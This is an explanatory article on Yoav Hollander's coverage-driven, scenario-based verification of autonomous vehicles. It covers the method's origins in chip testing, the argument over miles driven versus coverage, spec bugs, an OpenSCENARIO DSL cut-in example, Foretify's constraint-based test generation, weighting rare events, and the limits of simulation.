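# Yoav Hollander's scenario-based verification of autonomous vehicles

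## Where the method came from and the argument for it

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself, at least within stated conditions such as a particular city or dry weather. Before a company lets the public ride in one, it needs to find the faults in the driving system and gather evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, which engineers call verification. In one method, scenario-based verification, engineers write general descriptions of driving situations, such as another car cutting in ahead, and software turns each description into many tests, most of which run in simulation. The team then measures which situations it has tried and how the vehicle behaved. Yoav Hollander, who helped create the standard way of testing computer chips, has argued since 2015 that self-driving cars need the same kind of testing.

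Hollander created "e", a programming language for writing chip tests, and describes verification as finding bugs "before they annoy a customer / destroy a project / kill somebody" (Hollander, 2015). *Autonomous vehicle vision edging closer to reality with verification by Israel's Foretellix* (Sinai, 2020) reports that he founded the company Verisity in 1995 and stayed until Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, bought it ten years later. He had been blogging under the Foretellix name since 2015, and in early 2018 he founded the company Foretellix with Ziv Binyamini, a former Verisity colleague, and Gil Amid, a former Intel vice president. The company sells software for testing AVs, and Hollander is its chief technology officer, so he has a commercial interest in the method. Hollander (2025) notes in *The V&V method* that he also led the creation of three technical standards,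 including a language for describing driving scenarios.

The method is called coverage-driven verification (CDV). In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), Hollander writes that it became the standard methodology for chips. On its blog, Cadence calls it the dominant advanced technique. Hollander and Cadence have both sold CDV, but the claim is common among chip engineers.

### Testing an adder

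Chip engineers once wrote each test by hand, choosing some inputs, running the design in a simulator and comparing the output with the answer they expected. Later they let software pick the inputs at random, within constraints describing what the chip might receive. According to Cadence, this left them unsure which parts of the design they had tested, so they added measures of coverage.

The need for this method is easiest to see with an adder, a circuit that adds two whole numbers. A 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values, so two of them can form about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs. Testing every pair at a billion tests a second would take roughly 585 years. When somebody objects that a car can meet too many situations to test, Hollander likes to point out that engineers routinely test adders without trying every addition.

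Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016) works through a slightly larger case, an arithmetic unit that can add, subtract, multiply or divide. Hollander allows the tester one million tests. Drawing the numbers evenly from the whole range would waste nearly all of them. In a million draws, the chance that a given input ever equals zero is about 1 in 4,300, and small negative numbers would hardly come up. An experienced tester would worry about exactly these values. Hollander thinks copying the numbers that users typically feed into the unit is an equally bad way to find bugs.

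The tester sorts the possible values of each input into groups that might behave differently. Hollander suggests zero, the largest and smallest numbers the unit can hold, small and big positives, small and big negatives, and a group for any number at all. Each group is called a coverage bucket, and the software counts how often tests use values from it. The tester then "crosses" the buckets, so that the software also counts combinations of them. With eight groups for each of the two inputs and four operations, there are 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 combinations, and a million tests allow almost 4,000 for each. The software picks a new value from the bucket for each test, so tests of the same combination use many different numbers. A program checks the results because a million are too many for a person to check.

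A tester who knows how the unit works can add more buckets. For example, the unit might multiply two numbers below 64 by looking up the answer in a table, and use a slower procedure for everything else. Evenly distributed random draws would produce two numbers between 0 and 63 about once in 4.5 quadrillion tries, so a million such tests would almost certainly never use the table. The tester therefore adds a bucket for pairs below 64, and others for exactly 63, 64 and 65, to catch the fault if a programmer set the limit one too high or too low.

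Hollander compares the design to a big box of sand, its bugs to stones hidden in the sand, and the tests to a limited supply of arrows. If two small corners look suspicious, the tester might shoot 30% of the arrows into each and spread the remaining 40% over the rest of the box in case the suspicion is wrong. Hollander acknowledges that verification is never complete, that testing a bucket once will usually miss some of its bugs, and that testers may have forgotten a bucket.

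The comparison with driving works well for the size of the problem but less well for the checking. An adder has one right answer for each pair of numbers, while a car that meets a hesitant pedestrian may reasonably stop, slow down or steer around them, and a collision may be the other driver's fault. In Foretellix's *Dynamic verification in one picture* (2017), Hollander acknowledges that much of the checking for AVs is probabilistic and that their interactions with people are hard to verify. Someone testing a car also knows less at the start, because nobody has a full list of what can happen on a road, whereas an adder's inputs are always two numbers.

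### What Hollander found in Stuttgart

Hollander came from an industry that ran large batches of simulations overnight and checked them automatically. In 2015 he went to a new symposium on AV testing in Stuttgart to see whether the car industry did anything similar. In Foretellix's *My impressions from the Stuttgart Autonomous Vehicles Test & Development symposium*, he calls himself "a complete outsider". Most of the testing he heard about put a human driver in a real car or a driving simulator. A small share ran automatically on real hardware, and almost none ran in software alone. When speakers talked about simulation, they mostly meant something like a flight simulator, with a person in it.

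Some speakers favored random tests, with the randomness matched to real traffic. Hollander objected that such tests would never find a problem like railway tracks that reflect a car's radar. His rule is that "your testing should reflect expected usage, as well as your fears".

Engineers of large systems often use Monte Carlo simulation, running a simulation many times with random inputs. Foretellix's *terminology for multiple verification tribes* (2015) explains that they usually want to learn what typically happens, so they give each event its expected frequency. Coverage-driven verification (CDV) is meant to find corner cases instead. Suppose the radar problem arises on one trip in 100,000. A million simulated trips that copy real traffic will include it about ten times. A team worried about the problem can put it into every tenth run and study it a hundred thousand times, but the raw number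 of failures will then not show how often the car would fail on the road. In Foretellix's *How to write AV scenarios (and some notes about Pegasus)*, Hollander criticizes Pegasus, a German project on approving automated driving functions, for favoring expected frequencies. He grants that these are good for estimating how often a system fails, but objects that they find few rare bugs.

Hollander asked why the car industry had not already adopted something like CDV, and heard several reasons. Suppliers did not want to give competitors detailed models of their products. Many managers had learned the business when mechanics mattered more than software. Anyone can understand the result of a physical test, but the value of thousands of simplified simulations is hard to explain to a boss, and no regulator required such simulations. Hollander accepted that physical tests were indispensable as a final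 check, and thought that simulation would help engineers decide which ones to run. After the second Stuttgart symposium, Foretellix reported that verification had improved but still had "a long way to go". By 2026 Hollander described CDV as heavily used in AV safety.

### The argument about miles

AV companies have often reported their progress in miles driven and disengagements (when the automated system stops driving and a human takes over). Foretellix (2019) urged the industry to move from "Quantity of Miles" to "Quality of Coverage" in a press release for its Foretify software. It argued that neither miles nor disengagements correspond directly to the situations a vehicle must handle to be safe. For example, a car can drive many miles on quiet highways without encountering a child running into the road.

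There is also a statistical argument, which predates the company. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far AVs would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on US roads was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. An AV with a death rate of *r* per mile has a chance of *e*<sup>−*rN*</sup> of driving *N* miles without a death. To show with 95% confidence that an AV is no worse than human drivers, *N* must be large enough that this chance falls to 5% at the human death rate. That happens when *rN* is about 3, so the AV would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

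Those fleet sizes are now out of date. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published a comparison by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covering 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with no human at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The researchers work for Waymo, and the result depends on how they estimated the human rates, but differences this large are hard to explain away. The RAND arithmetic helps to show why so few miles were enough, since injuries are far more common than deaths and a large difference takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one. By September 2025 Waymo's own count had reached 127 million miles.

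So the argument against using miles driven as evidence needs narrowing. For a large fleet that has been on the road for years, miles are good evidence about injuries, probably the best there is, but weak evidence about deaths. At the human rate, 127 million miles would result in about 1.4 deaths, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have about a one in four chance of driving that far without one.

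Miles already driven are also weaker evidence about a new version of the software than about the versions that drove them. A record built up over several years combines many versions, and a new version begins with no miles of its own. The same goes for a new city. Hollander (2025), in the slides *Spec bugs*, insists that a company must fully verify each new version and each new operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to drive. He mentions the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded because its builders had reused software from an earlier rocket that flew differently. A small update to a well-tested system hardly seems to put its whole record in doubt, but no one can tell from the record which updates have small effects. The record is also weak evidence about rare events. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles would have come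 up about once in Waymo's 127 million, and one good outcome is little evidence that the car handles it reliably.

Scenario tests have a clear advantage for rare events, since a team can run each one thousands of times before it releases the software. But Foretellix's slogan goes too far if it means that coverage can replace miles driven. A team could test every kind of situation it had thought of and still not know its car's crash rate, because it had deliberately made dangerous situations more common in its tests than they are on the road.

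### Expected bugs, unexpected bugs and spec bugs

Hollander's argument rests on a view about which faults matter most. Suppose an AV fails to stop in time for a cyclist because its camera is slightly weak, its software combines the sensor data slightly too slowly and its brakes are not quite good enough. Foretellix calls this an expected bug because the engineers knew that each weakness was possible, though they missed the combined effect. Hollander admits that the name is slightly misleading, since nobody expected the particular failure. Such bugs suit an orderly search because, according to Foretellix's *What's new in AV verification* (2017), they often involve quantities that change continuously. A team can therefore test a grid of speeds and distances and make the grid finer where the results look bad.

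Unexpected bugs come from causes that nobody had listed. Some are programming errors. For example, the software that plans the braking might misbehave only when a certain memory buffer is full and an urgent message from another car arrives at the same moment. Hollander is most interested in the others, which he calls spec bugs and defines as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". A spec bug can exist even when the programmers did exactly what the requirements asked.

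His favorite example is from Pittsburgh, where in 2019 a Starship delivery robot stood still on the ramp between a street and the sidewalk while a student in a wheelchair was trying to get off the crossing. *The Pitt News*, the University of Pittsburgh's student newspaper, covered the incident. Most engineers would choose standing still as the safe behavior for a confused robot, but here it kept a person in the road. In his 2025 slides, Hollander says that "probably" nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. Foretellix dropped the "probably" in a 2026 post, writing that this never occurred to anyone. The earlier wording is better because Hollander cites no document from the robot's makers.

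Foretellix's *It's the spec bugs that kill you* gives an older and deadlier example. A US soldier in Afghanistan used a GPS device to enter the coordinates for an air strike, saw a low-battery warning, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The battery change had reset the coordinates to the device's own position, and the strike killed the soldier and three comrades. The programmer had probably followed a specification in which the reset made perfect sense, and the problem was how it interacted with everything around it. Hollander again says only that this was probably a spec bug and that he has no further information about the system.

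That essay opens with the claim that most bugs that kill people are spec bugs. It gives no count, and the later posts base the claim on Hollander's experience. Spec bugs would be hard to count anyway, since almost any accident can look afterwards like something the requirements should have mentioned. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that spec bugs get past precautions that work well against other faults. For example, if a car has three copies of every critical computer but nobody considered what it should do when another car backs into it, all three will make the same mistake.

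It is less obvious that random testing would find such bugs. Hollander mainly suggests mixing many kinds of situation in one run, so that unplanned combinations can occur. A simulator might well produce a parked robot and a wheelchair user at the same ramp. But a program has to detect the problem, and one that checks only for collisions will pass the run. Hollander proposes also checking for milder warning signs that come before an accident. For the robot, somebody would have had to think of checking whether people nearby could get where they were going.

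### Driving systems that start with almost no specification

A traditional AV has separate components that detect objects, predict what other road users will do and plan a path. Engineers write a specification of what each component must deliver to the next, and testers can check the component against it. In many newer, end-to-end systems, a single neural network learns to go from sensor data to driving, so engineers never write most of those specifications. In the October 2025 slides, Hollander says that developers of such systems often start with "almost no spec". They train the network to imitate good human drivers, then improve it by rewarding good driving and penalizing bad driving. The initial requirement is roughly to drive like a good human, but more safely.

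Developers then add scenarios and checks as they go, for safety, traffic law and so on, and Hollander says these in a sense become the specification. Testers also can no longer check the system piece by piece, and mostly have to judge it by how the whole car behaves. Hollander's *Coverage-driven alignment* (2026) presents coverage as a partial substitute for the missing structure. Even without a separate prediction component to evaluate, a team can find that the car does badly in rain at junctions with aggressive drivers, and can then test those conditions more, train on them or keep the car out of them.

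Hollander concludes from this that testing takes up a growing share of the work as AI makes driving software easier to produce. The conclusion suits a company that sells testing tools, though the reasoning seems sound. Omissions are also harder to catch than they were with chips. A chip tester who forgot a feature could still come across it in the design documents. If the scenarios and checks are the specification, a situation missing from the tests is also missing from the requirements, and there may be no other document where anyone would notice the gap.

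## Writing an abstract scenario and generating tests from it

Hollander's most detailed example of a scenario comes from a 2018 post for Foretellix. The AV is approaching a junction, with another car close behind, when the traffic light turns yellow. The AV either stops or drives on. If it drives on, a third car accelerates into the junction across its path.

### The yellow light

The tester controls the traffic light, the other two cars, the weather and everything else in the scene except the AV. The tester can't tell the AV to stop or to approach at exactly 50 km/h, but can turn the light yellow just when the AV reaches a suitable speed and distance.

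Hollander lists many parameters that could vary from run to run, including the AV's speed and distance from the junction when the light changes, the size of the junction, the gap to the car behind, and how long before or after its own green light the crossing car sets off. Weather, lighting, road surface and local traffic rules can vary too. There are far too many combinations to measure them all, so Hollander picks three things to track. The AV's speed when the light turns yellow gets five coverage buckets, and the speed of the car behind relative to the AV gets three. The outcome gets four: the AV crosses safely, the car behind hits it, the crossing car hits it, or something else bad happens. Combining these gives 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 buckets.

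The list has no outcome for an AV that stops safely at the light, which must be one of the most common results. Hollander does suggest elsewhere in the post that testers could record whether the AV stopped. Adding a safe stop as a fifth outcome would give 75 buckets. A team can arrange most of the 15 combinations of speeds, but it can't fill the buckets at will because the outcome depends partly on the AV. A good AV should leave many of the collision buckets empty.

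A collision in this scenario may not be the AV's fault. The AV may have stopped correctly while the car behind failed to, or crossed correctly while the other car set off too early. With some parameter values, the AV can't avoid being hit. Suppose the AV and the car behind are both doing 54 km/h, or 15 meters per second, and can brake equally hard. If the driver behind takes a second to react, that car travels 15 meters before it starts to brake, so with a gap of 5 meters it will hit an AV that brakes as hard as it can. To decide whether the AV made a mistake, the tester has to check whether it could have braked more gently or driven on.

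Sometimes the safer choice is illegal. Hollander imagines an AV approaching a red light at an almost empty junction, with a car right behind it. Crossing carries a 1% chance of an accident and stopping carries a 50% chance. But if the AV crosses and has an accident, it may well be legally to blame.

### Four levels of detail

ASAM, a car-industry standards association, includes in one of its standards a section called *Scenario abstraction*, which distinguishes four levels of detail for describing scenarios. A functional scenario is ordinary prose, like the description of the yellow light above. An abstract scenario expresses the same idea formally, so that a program can read it. In this example, it specifies a junction with a traffic light, one car behind the AV in its lane, and another arriving from the side. It need not name a particular junction or speed. A logical scenario gives ranges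 for the parameters. For example, it might specify a particular junction, an AV speed of 40 to 60 km/h and a gap of 5 to 20 meters. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a value, such as 52 km/h and 8 meters.

Choosing each value separately from its range can produce impossible tests. In ASAM's example of a logical scenario, a car drives for 24 seconds, starts at 0 to 20 km/h, finishes at 40 to 80 km/h and covers between 90 and 325 meters. A program could pick a start at 0, a finish at 40 km/h and a distance of 325 meters, but a car that speeds up steadily from 0 to 40 km/h covers only about 133 meters in 24 seconds. An abstract scenario can include constraints that relate these values to each other, and software then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints.

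### A scenario in code

Testers can write abstract scenarios in OpenSCENARIO DSL, a programming language made for this purpose. Foretellix has led its development. The current version, 2.2.0, dates from March 19, 2026 (ASAM, 2026). In the short scenario below, another car cuts in ahead of the AV. The syntax comes from ASAM's *Movement modifiers* and the standard's tutorial.

```
scenario cut_in:
    other_car: vehicle
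    from_side: side_left_right

    do serial():
        approach: parallel(duration: [3s..6s]):
            sut.vehicle.drive()
            other_car.drive() with:
                lane(side_of: sut.vehicle, side: from_side, at: end)
                position([10m..20m], ahead_of: sut.vehicle, at: end)
        move_in: parallel(duration: [2s..4s]):
            sut.vehicle.drive()
            other_car.drive() with:
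                lane(same_as: sut.vehicle, at: end)
                position([10m..30m], ahead_of: sut.vehicle, at: end)

extend cut_in:
    cover(from_side, event: end, target: 10)
```

The first line names the scenario, and the indented lines below belong to it. `other_car: vehicle` creates a second vehicle without specifying its type, so the software may choose a van in one test and a bus in the next. `from_side` is a variable that can be left or right. The AV needs no such line because the tutorial assumes it already exists as `sut.vehicle` (`sut` stands for "system under test").

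`do serial():` runs phases one after the other. The first phase, `approach`, lasts three to six seconds, and `parallel` means that both cars drive at the same time. `sut.vehicle.drive()` places no conditions on the AV. The word `with` attaches two conditions to the other car, which by the end of the phase must be one lane to the chosen side of the AV and 10 to 20 meters ahead of it. In the second phase, `move_in`, the other car must end up in the AV's lane, 10 to 30 meters ahead.

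`extend` adds to an existing scenario, even from a separate file, without changing the original text. Here `cover` sets a target of 10 cut-ins from each side and records the side when the scenario ends. If the tests produce too few from the right, ASAM suggests adding another extension with a constraint, which in this example would be `keep(from_side == right)`. The original text doesn't specify a map, so the software can place the cut-in on any stretch of road that fits.

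Small differences in wording can change the test a good deal. `speed(speed: [30kph..70kph])` makes the software choose one speed and hold it, while `speed(speed_range: [30kph..70kph])` allows the speed to vary during the phase. Positions relative to another vehicle normally depend on that vehicle's actual movement. If the AV changes lanes to get away during `move_in`, the other car has to follow it into the new lane, and the test is no longer an ordinary cut-in. Adding `track: projected` to the two conditions makes the other car aim for where the AV would have been if it had kept its speed and direction.

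### From constraints to a plan

Foretellix's user guide *Understanding generation* describes how Foretify, the company's testing software, turns such a text into something a simulator can run. Foretify combines the scenario with a map to form one large set of constraints, then searches for values that satisfy them all. Afterwards it makes further calculations, and if these don't fit the solution, it searches again, up to 50 times by default.

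Foretify also adds constraints that the tester didn't write. The distance a car covers must equal its average speed multiplied by the time, cars must not overlap, and each must have a drivable route. A car's sideways acceleration also can't exceed a maximum, *a*. To change lanes in time *t*, a car accelerates sideways for half the time and decelerates for the other half, so it can move at most *at*²/4 sideways. If *a* is 2 meters per second squared and the lane is 3.5 meters wide, the change takes at least 2.65 seconds. With those values, Foretify would never use the shortest durations that the `move_in` phase above allows.

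Sometimes no solution satisfies all the constraints. In the guide's example, a car must drive at 10 to 20 meters per second for 3 to 4 seconds and cover 100 to 150 meters, but 4 seconds at 20 meters per second covers only 80 meters. Foretify can report which constraints conflict, though it may also list unrelated ones. No single search strategy works for every scenario, so Foretify has six and tries three of them by default. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that the scenario is impossible.

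Some of the built-in constraints make cars drive the way people ordinarily do. By default, cars keep to the speed limit and stay in their lane unless the scenario gives them a reason to leave it. The program can drop these two constraints when they make a solution too hard to find, and testers can switch them off. They keep the traffic believable but make strange driving less common in randomly generated tests, so a tester who wants a driver to change lanes for no reason has to ask for it.

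The result is a plan for each vehicle that lists the speed, road, lane and position it should have reached at specific times. A number called the seed determines the random choices, and Foretellix's *Glossary* explains that the same seed and inputs produce the same test.

Customers need not write everything themselves. Foretellix's *Foretify Generate* advertises more than 200 ready-made abstract scenarios for city streets, highways and other settings, and says they can generate millions of concrete ones. The company also sells packages for particular uses, including highway driving, trucking and mining. According to Foretellix's *ASAM OpenSCENARIO® DSL*, these come with test plans, maps, coverage definitions and programs that check the results. ASAM's standard has a few longer examples, including one based on a Euro NCAP (European crash-test program) procedure, but ASAM's *Scenario examples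 (informative)* warns that they are not ready to simulate.

### When the AV does something else

The plan is partly a guess, because the AV makes its own decisions. If the AV slows down early, a car that follows its plan exactly may cut in 60 meters ahead of the AV instead of 20, and the run will test almost nothing.

Foretify therefore keeps adjusting the other road users during the run. A model of a human driver steers each car toward the next point in its plan. If the car leaves the plan, for example to avoid a collision, the software tries to bring it back. Foretellix's *Foretify™ Core* goes further and says that all road users adapt to the AV "to ensure the scenario intent is met". This is an overstatement, because if the AV never leaves a parking space, no adjustment will produce a cut-in on the highway. The glossary more modestly describes a feature for handling "minor deviations or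 uncertainties".

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, describes a similar method. During each run, its software repeatedly solves the constraints, starting from every road user's current position, and replans their movements.

### The same text as a search query

Because the AV can prevent the planned situation from occurring, someone has to check afterwards whether it did. In Foretellix's *Bridging AV verification and AV regulation*, Hollander proposes that a scenario should specify both how to try to bring a situation about and how to recognize that it has happened. He wants the second part defined precisely. Two simulators may produce a cut-in in different ways, but they should identify it and measure its speed and distance in the same way.

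ASAM's standard defines which records of traffic count as examples of a scenario and lets the makers of simulation software decide how to produce them. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) writes out the rules for part of the language. A record matches two phases in series if it can be split into a part that matches the first phase, followed by a part that matches the second. It matches two parallel actions if the whole record matches both. For the cut-in above, a program would look for a moment when the other car was in the next lane and 10 to 20 meters ahead, and then for a later moment when it was in the AV's lane.

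A program can apply these rules to a simulation or to a recording of a real drive, provided the recording shows where the vehicles and lanes were. A company with thousands of hours of recordings can search them for cut-ins and measure the gap in each.

The two uses can require different constraints, however. The sample scenario specifies a gap of at least 10 meters, which is reasonable for generating tests. As a search query, it would miss a recording of a driver who cut in 8 meters ahead, which might be the one the team most needs to see. Foretellix's glossary has separate entries for "generation scenarios" and "evaluation scenarios", which suggests that engineers often write different versions for the two uses. Other situations are difficult to define at all. In the 2025 slides, Hollander gives the example of a pedestrian who hesitates and suggests using AI models to find such moments.

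Bartocci and colleagues show that generating tests from abstract scenarios also works outside Foretellix. Their open-source program, RoadLogic, generates simulations from a scenario, checks them against it, and keeps only those that match. It produced realistic, matching simulations within minutes. Its developers knew of no earlier open-source program that could generate tests from the language, so until 2026 anyone who wanted to do so probably had to buy a commercial tool or build one.

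### Mixing scenarios

Hollander used the yellow-light example to explain what he thought was missing from the German project Pegasus, whose approach he called "actually quite good". He had not attended its symposium and worked from the slides. As he understood it, Pegasus mostly ran each scenario alone, with many parameters, whereas he wanted to run several scenarios at once.

For example, an AV's front cameras might fail just before the junction, so that it has to rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to find a safe place to stop. Lidar can't detect the traffic light's color. A team that tests camera failures only on an open road, and yellow lights only with working cameras, may never notice the problem. If the software can combine the two scenarios, it might find the problem even if nobody thought about lidar and colors.

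In the 2025 slides, Hollander recommends "shallow" mixing, or combining many kinds of difficulty without exploring any one in great depth. His example is an August 2023 collision in San Francisco between a Cruise driverless taxi and a fire engine. The fire engine was on the wrong side of the road and going through a red light. Each is fairly ordinary for a fire engine, and an AV might cope with either one alone.

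This combination is easier to see after the accident than before. To generate it, a team would have needed a scenario in which emergency vehicles could use the wrong side of the road, and another in which they could ignore red lights. Mixing scenarios saves the team from having to think of every combination, but it can't supply a scenario that nobody has written. With 200 scenarios, there are 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Many would make no sense, but no team could write out the rest by hand.

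Hollander admits that isolated scenarios are easier to understand and debug. When an AV brakes for no obvious reason in a run with a snowstorm, a pedestrian and a failed sensor, an engineer has to work out which of them contributed to the braking. It seems sensible to start with isolated scenarios and mix them once the AV handles each one reliably.

Mixing also affects when the software can make its choices. Pegasus favored planning each test beforehand and saving it as a file, which engineers can inspect and move between simulators. Hollander argued that nobody can plan a complicated mixture completely in advance, so the software should make some choices during the run, depending on where everyone is. Foretify now plans first and adjusts during the run.

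### Rare events and real frequencies

Hollander also disagreed with Pegasus about frequencies, since he wanted rare dangers to come up far more often in tests than on the road.

The earlier example of railway tracks that confuse a car's radar, with invented numbers, shows how much forcing a rare problem to occur can distort the raw failure count. Suppose the problem again arises on one drive in 100,000, and the car crashes in 2% of those drives and in one in 100,000 of the others. If the team does a million runs at the realistic rate, there is about an 82% chance that it will see no radar crashes, so it would probably miss the fault. If it forces the problem into a tenth of the runs, it would see about 2,000 radar crashes, but the crash rate across all the runs would be about one in 500, roughly 200 times the real one.

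The team can correct for this by weighting each run by how common that kind of drive is on the road divided by how common it is in the tests. The weight is 0.00001 / 0.1, or 0.0001, for runs with the radar problem and 0.99999 / 0.9, or about 1.11, for the others.

| Kind of run | Runs | Crashes in the tests | Weight | Estimated crashes per million real drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the radar problem | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
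| Without it | 900,000 | 9 | 1.11 | 10 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,009 | | 10.2 |

The corrected estimate is about one crash in 98,000 drives. Fixing the radar would barely change that total, which is not apparent from the raw count. The estimate is still rough because almost all of it comes from just nine crashes. The forced runs measure the radar's contribution precisely but add no information about the rest.

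The correction works only if the team knows how often the problem occurs on real roads. If the true figure were one drive in 10,000, the radar would cause 2 crashes per million drives instead of 0.2. Rare events are hard to count, so this number will often be a guess. The forced runs must also resemble the real cases in other ways. If the tests combine the railway tracks with heavy rain more often than happens on real roads, the 2% will probably be too high unless the team corrects for the rain as well. In a test that mixes many scenarios, the team would need to know how often each combination occurs on the road and how likely the software was to generate it. That likelihood may be hard to work out when a constraint solver picks the values and the other cars adapt during the run.

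The simulated car also has to crash about as often as the real one would in the same situation. A situation that never appears in the tests adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the road, because there are no runs to weight.

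## Running the tests and measuring the results

A crash rate estimated from simulation can be only as accurate as the simulated car's resemblance to the real one. That resemblance depends largely on how much real equipment the test includes. A team can choose anything from pure software to a complete car on a track.

### From software to the test track

Hollander described the usual setup for software-only testing in Foretellix's *Stuttgart impressions*, a 2018 symposium report. One program simulates the world, including roads, cars and pedestrians, and sends the AV what its sensors would detect. A second program simulates the AV and sends back its new position. A team can run thousands of copies at once and simulate as many crashes as it needs.

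Sensor data is the weak point of simulation. According to Foretellix, cameras are fairly easy to simulate, though fog and glare have to look natural. Lidar needs realistic noise, for example from snow. Radar is the hardest because its signals bounce off guardrails and wet roads and create "ghost" objects that move like real ones.

Many teams therefore skip the sensors in some of their tests. In a sensor-bypass test, the simulator gives the planning software a list of the objects around the car, with some errors added on purpose. This tests whether the AV leaves room for a cyclist it knows about, but it won't reveal that the camera misses cyclists at dusk unless someone thought to add that error. An end-to-end system is a single network, so it may have nowhere to insert the list.

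A hardware-in-the-loop rig runs some of the car's real electronics in a simulated world. Engineers can use it to find faults that depend on the actual components, such as a computer that reacts too slowly. But the tests run in real time, and each test run in parallel needs its own set of hardware. Butcher (2021), in *dSpace and Foretellix collaborate on ADAS and AV testing systems*, reported that the two companies were connecting Foretify to dSPACE's vehicle models for use in software and on such rigs.

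Only a track or road test uses the whole car, with real tires on a real surface. Foretellix describes demonstrations in Las Vegas in 2022 and 2023 by Luminar, a lidar maker, using cars with five-star Euro NCAP ratings. When a child dummy replaced the adult pedestrian dummy, or the dummy crossed at a slight angle, many of the cars braked too late or not at all. Luminar had a commercial reason to show the weaknesses of existing systems, but the result is a good argument for varying a test. However, a track can handle only a limited number of runs. One Euro NCAP test of lane keeping with an oncoming car uses a straight road and five sideways drift speeds. Foretellix would also vary both cars' speeds from 50 to 130 km/h, the curve of the road and the timing of the swerve, which soon requires far more runs than that.

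Track results can also be incomplete. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) reports on a three-year project that ran the same five use cases in simulation and with a Volvo XC90 on a track. Track time was scarce and sensor failures left gaps in the data, so fewer test cases had complete results to compare. The simulated sensors, however, were often "ideal", meaning they never failed to detect anything. All ten survey respondents had encountered mismatches between simulated and real sensors. A survey of ten people from one project can't show how common the problem is across the industry, but the respondents included carmakers, simulation specialists and test-track operators.

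In principle, one scenario can run in all these places. ASAM's *Workflows for test engineers* lists this among the intended uses of its scenario language, including tests in a real car with a robot or a person driving. But there seems to be no published account of a Foretify scenario running on a track, so it is unclear how well Foretify's adjustments during a run would work if real cars and pedestrian dummies had to carry them out. Waabi adds simulated road users to the sensor data of a real truck driving around a track, as Urtasun (2025) describes in *The ultimate driving test for AI*. The truck's brakes and tires are real, but the test still depends on convincing sensor data for the simulated traffic.

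### What makes a simulator trustworthy

Experts in the Volvo project said there was no standard way to know when a simulation was good enough. ISO, the international standards organization, published a scheme for judging this on October 7, 2026. ISO (2026) sets criteria and procedures for judging a whole virtual test environment. The scheme covers closed-loop tests, in which the simulated world responds to the AV, and open-loop tests, in which the AV's decisions don't affect what happens next. According to an earlier ISO abstract, the scheme might extend to hardware rigs.

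According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the scheme covers the simulator's performance, development and use. Use is easy to neglect, but a simulator that is accurate enough for lane changes on a dry highway may be quite misleading about braking on ice.

The scheme excludes the assessment of individual sensor and vehicle models, so a team still needs another way to check its simulated radar. It also excludes the performance of the driving system, which can be poor even when the simulator is excellent.

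### Three obstacles from 2018

Hollander's 2018 report was mostly about what he called "mechanical" problems, which could ruin a test program even if its scenarios were perfect.

Hollander complained most about runs that nobody could repeat. Even with the same seed, the AV may behave differently each time. Many teams built their simulations on ROS (Robot Operating System), an open-source framework that runs its parts as separate processes. The order in which these processes run can vary, so a braking command may arrive slightly earlier in one run than in another.

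When reruns of the same test give different results, it is hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a fault appears in only 20% of reruns. One clean run after an engineer changes the code is weak evidence, because 80% of runs were clean before the change. The engineer would need 14 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of missing an unrepaired fault below 5%. A team can get as much variety as it wants by changing the seed, and Hollander dismissed the idea that variation between reruns is useful for covering more cases. He suggested a version of ROS that would schedule its processes according to a seed, and offered a small grant to anyone who built it.

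The second obstacle was hardware that had to be present in every test. Many AVs run their neural networks on special chips, and Hollander believed most of these chips had no fast, accurate software model, so a team that wanted to run 1,000 simulations at once would have to buy and maintain 1,000 chips. He admitted he had no first-hand knowledge of such test rigs and might be wrong.

The third was behavior that changed between software versions. Retraining a network can change how an AV drives in many small ways, all of them acceptable, so comparing a new run with an old one doesn't show whether anything is wrong. Hollander suggested keeping a few strict pass-or-fail tests and judging most other behavior statistically, over many runs.

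In 2025, Hollander still listed repeatability among the traps of AV testing, and he recommended precise timing and a fixed seed for the AI. His list no longer mentioned chips, which is only weak evidence that they have become less of a problem. Suppliers still guard their designs, though. Nine of the ten respondents in the Volvo project had run into trade-secret problems, and some said that suppliers would not provide accurate models of their sensors.

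Changes between software versions can also make a test useless without anyone noticing. In an example from Foretellix, an AV was recorded driving at 60 km/h when another car merged about 10 meters ahead. A later version of the software drives the same stretch at 80 km/h. It gains about 5.6 meters per second on the recorded drive, so within two seconds it has made up the 10 meters, and the other car merges behind it. The AV passes the test without facing a cut-in.

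Foretellix is developing an AI tool for this. An engineer writes the test's purpose in plain English, and the tool judges after each run whether the test achieved it. The company gives no figures for how often the tool is right. Measuring coverage is a simpler check in cases like this one. If the software counts only cut-ins that actually happened ahead of the AV, the count will drop to zero even though the test still passes.

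### The missing overtakings

Foretellix's *AV coverage and performance metrics* gives an example of how these counts can reveal an untested combination. A team has run an overtaking scenario 2,000 times. The overtaking was on the right in 500 runs and at 70 to 80 km/h in 90, but no run had both.

If side and speed were unrelated, a quarter of the 90 fast overtakings, or about 22, should have been on the right. The chance of getting none would be less than one in 100 billion. So something is preventing fast overtakings on the right, and running more tests may never produce one.

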